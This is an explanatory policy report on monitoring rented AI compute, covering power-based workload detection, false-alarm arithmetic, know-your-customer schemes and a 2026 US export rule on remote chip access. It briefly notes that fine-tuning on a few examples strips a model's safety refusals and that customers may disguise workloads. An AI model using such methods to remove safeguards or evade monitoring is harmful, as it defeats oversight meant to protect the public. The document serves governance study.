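Measurements of the hardware can narrow down the kind of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tried to identify the work from the power supply of a single H200. They clamped a probe around the supply cables and recorded changes in current for five seconds at a time. For each of 17 open-weight models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, they made 10 recordings of the model generating text and 30 of it being trained, including with full fine-tuning and LoRA. They made another 250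 recordings of non-AI work and an idle chip.

A program then sorted the 930 recordings into training, text generation and non-AI work. It was right 97 percent of the time on models it had not been trained on. Training stands out mainly because the optimiser updates the weights, which doesn't happen when a model generates text. The update moves a lot of data but needs little arithmetic, so the chip briefly draws less power. The method worked almost as well with one in every 256 readings, so a less sensitive instrument would probably be enough.

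These were ordinary jobs that the researchers ran themselves on one chip. A real data centre has more varied hardware and software, and some customers may try to disguise what they are doing. Providers don't normally have such probes, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats it as an open question whether the data they already collect can identify jobs reliably. Gargiulo and Kulp cite a more recent study, from 2026, that reliably detected training from the chip's own readings, taken once a second, when the operator wasn't hiding it.

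Even a perfect version of this method would identify only the kind of work. Fine-tuning a model to write poems involves the same operations, in the same order, as fine-tuning it to answer questions about weapons. The difference is in the training data, and cloud companies design their systems so that the companies don't normally see customers' data. According to Heim and colleagues, the companies look at this data only with permission, when maintenance requires it, or when the law compels them.

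Providers may eventually be able to check some facts about a customer's computing without seeing the code or data. Many modern chips, including the H100, have a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which can keep code and data secret while confirming chosen facts about them. A customer could use one to prove which dataset a training run used without showing it to the provider. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully tested this in commercial use. It also suits customers who want to prove that they followed a rule, and a person with something to hide has no reason to volunteer. A government could require such proofs, but the paperwork for a $2 fine-tuning run would cost more than the computing.

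### Why small jobs are hard to police

Suppose a provider did have a detector for harmful jobs. The numbers in this example are invented. In one year, customers run a million ordinary small jobs and ten harmful ones. The detector catches all ten, but it also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the ordinary jobs:

share of alarms that are correct = 10 / (10 + 0.01 x 1,000,000) = about 0.1 percent

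The provider would have to investigate about 1,000 innocent customers for every guilty one. The table shows how this changes with the false-alarm rate, assuming each investigation takes half an hour and costs $50.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Cost per harmful job found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.02% | $250,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | $50,000 |
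| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | $5,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% | $100 |

For half its alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only one in every 100,000 ordinary jobs. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that recognised types of AI model from hardware data with 95 percent accuracy. They warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

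A second check with the same error rate would reduce the 10,000 false alarms to 100 if its errors were independent of the first check's, but they rarely are. For example, both checks would probably wrongly flag a security company that trains a model to recognise computer viruses.

The example is also optimistic, because no hardware signal shows whether a job is harmful. A provider could realistically detect only that a job is fine-tuning. If 200,000 of the million jobs were fine-tuning runs, a perfect detector would flag all 200,000, and the provider would still have to find the ten harmful ones among them.

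Large runs are easier to police because there are few of them. If a provider had 200 customers a year (again an invented number) who each rented more than 10,000 chips, a 1 percent false-alarm rate would mean two false alarms, and the provider could talk to all 200 customers.

### Services that handle the data themselves

A managed fine-tuning service such as Tinker can see much more, because the customer sends it the training examples. The service could screen those examples before training, test the finished model on harmful requests, and filter the model's answers for as long as it hosts the model.

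Testing the model on 200 requests with 500-token answers (100,000 tokens in total) would cost 6 cents with Qwen3-8B and $2.50 with Kimi K3.1 Pro at Tinker's prices. If the original model refused 95 percent of the requests and the new version refuses 10 percent, the training has removed most of the safeguards.

Testing the finished model is probably more informative than screening the training examples. Ten examples were enough to undermine GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards, and harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals by accident. The test would catch both cases.

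A low refusal rate doesn't prove bad intent, since the customer may be a safety researcher or may not know that the refusals are gone. Without deciding which is true, the service can leave its filters on and ask for an explanation. A false alarm would then harm an innocent customer far less than a report to the authorities would. Ansari notes that controls on the platform around a model can persist after fine-tuning removes the controls inside it. But if the service lets customers download their adapters, it can't control the downloaded copies.

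Screening training examples reduces customers' privacy, because the service has to process data that may include a hospital's case notes or a law firm's correspondence. Automatic screening with strict limits on what staff can read would help, but some customers will still prefer to rent chips and keep their data to themselves, most of them for good reasons.

### Proposals to check customers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing to establish who their customers are, as banks must before they open an account. The government would set a compute threshold with the industry's help and adjust it over time. Providers would keep records on customers above it and report the high-risk ones. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to build the capacity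 to enforce the scheme, and to persuade other countries to adopt similar ones.

The scheme's threshold is meant to capture risky frontier development while burdening everyone else as little as possible. It would therefore deliberately leave out individuals, including someone with $99,000 to spend on computing.

Heim and colleagues developed the idea into four roles for providers. A provider would protect its customers' models against theft, record how much computing each customer used, verify what customers reported about their training, and cut off those who broke the rules. Customers able to train a frontier model would face checks like those banks make on high-risk clients, including on who ultimately owns the company. Small customers could be exempt from the safety rules altogether.

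Providers can easily close a customer's account, and they already do this. They can't currently block a particular model, because they can't tell which model a customer is running without looking at the customer's code or data.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, even a student renting one chip for an afternoon. US customers would not have faced this check. Providers and resellers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained the largest models. Heim and colleagues report that critics thought identifying all foreign customers would do little against cyberattacks, intrude on privacy and make American providers less competitive.

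The rule was still a proposal when, in January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI reporting duty. The broader identity checks came from an earlier order on cyberattacks, so the revocation didn't settle what would happen to them. It is still unclear whether the department will finish the rule.

Customer checks have since become a condition of some chip exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is in charge of export controls, set the terms for applying to sell H200s and similar chips to China in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The buyer must have strict know-your-customer procedures to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The seller must also give the US government a list of remote users who are located in, or have parent companies in, any of eight places, including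 China, Russia and Iran. These checks concern who uses the chips, so a permitted user could still fine-tune a model for any purpose.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until recently, US export controls covered the sale of chips but not their rental. BIS decided in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing over the cloud wasn't an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in a third country. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way.

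The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the data centre that will use them provides more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

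The rule counts data centres together if they are linked and work as one. It also covers chips that a data centre bought for another purpose and later uses in this way. Data centres that already provided this much computing to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, so the details may change.

Total processing performance, or TPP, measures a chip's speed and takes account of the precision of its arithmetic:

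TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second x bits per operation

An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 x 16, or about 15,800. In 8-bit arithmetic it is twice as fast but each operation has half as many bits, so the result is the same. The threshold is therefore:

12,000,000 / 15,800 = about 760 H100s

Renting 760 H100s costs about $2,280 an hour at the reference rate. The top budget of $99,000 would pay for 43 hours, if a provider would rent that many chips to an individual. A full year would cost $20 million. The eight-chip machine that suits most five-figure projects has about 1 percent of the threshold's TPP, and the 32 H100s that can run Kimi K3 have about 4 percent.

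TPP measures chip speed, while the thresholds in AI laws apply to the total operations in a training run. At 40 percent utilisation, 760 H100s would pass the EU's 10^23 FLOP line in four days but would need more than a year to reach 10^25. The export rule therefore covers companies with much less computing than the leading AI developers, but its threshold is still far above what an individual can afford.

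The rule wouldn't help a provider spot a harmful fine-tuning job, because it depends on where a customer's company is based and how much computing the company gets. Its main effect on monitoring is probably to give data centre operators near the threshold a strong reason to find out who owns their larger customers.

### What stricter checks would cost

Extending identity checks to everyone who rents a chip would create a record of who rented computing and when, which the authorities could use for other purposes. Heim and colleagues point out that in 2022 the US government used foreign-intelligence powers to get access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. The EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending Europeans' personal data to the United States, and an American duty to collect information on European customers could face similar legal challenges in the EU.

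Monitoring a model's use is even more intrusive than monitoring its training, as Ansari notes, because people's questions to a model reveal a lot about them. It is also harder to organise, because customer checks suit a few large customers with long rentals better than millions of short requests, many of them sent automatically by other programs.

Checks also add the largest percentage to the price of the smallest jobs. If verifying an identity costs $5 (an invented figure), it adds 0.05 percent to the price of a $10,000 project but more than triples the price of a $2 fine-tuning run. A customer would normally need only one check per provider, so the cost would matter little to regular users. Small providers might find checks harder to manage, because they need compliance staff and software however few customers they have. Heim and colleagues warn that new duties could strengthen the largest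 cloud companies. Those companies charge two or three times as much for an H100 as specialist clouds and marketplaces do, so individuals would suffer most if the smaller providers closed.

Rules in one country also give customers a reason to rent in another. Providers in many countries can supply a single machine with eight chips, but few can supply tens of thousands of connected chips. Agreement among a handful of countries might therefore be enough to cover frontier training, while covering small jobs would require agreement almost everywhere. Heim and colleagues suggest a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. They expect coordination to be harder for AI because some governments may keep their rules loose to attract business.

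Monitoring rented chips does not cover chips that people own. The largest budget could buy two or three H100s, and an ordinary gaming card can fine-tune a small model. Even a perfect record of every training job would miss anyone who downloads a model that has no safeguards. The leading AI companies also own many of their chips, but the authorities at least know whom to inspect. For these companies, Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers, since a company that supplies its own computing has little reason to report its own violations.

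### Where monitoring still helps

Most of these objections are much weaker for large runs. A company that spends $200 million on training can afford an identity check, and the provider probably knows the company well already. The provider can tell from the bill alone that the customer could have passed a legal threshold. Regulators could also use the provider's records to check the figures that developers report.

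Records are also useful after an incident, including one caused by an individual. The base-rate problem mostly disappears because investigators start from a known harm, so the provider doesn't need to judge a million other jobs. If police trace an attack to a modified model running on a rented machine, they can ask the provider who rented the machine that day, and a court can decide whether to allow the request. Other customers lose no privacy beyond the billing records the provider already keeps.

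This works only if the provider still has the records and the customer's details are genuine. A rule could therefore require providers to verify a payment method and keep billing records for a fixed number of years, without requiring them to analyse what small customers do. Tracing someone after the first attack would be too late to prevent it, but could help the police stop the same person from trying again, and the risk of being traced might deter some people.
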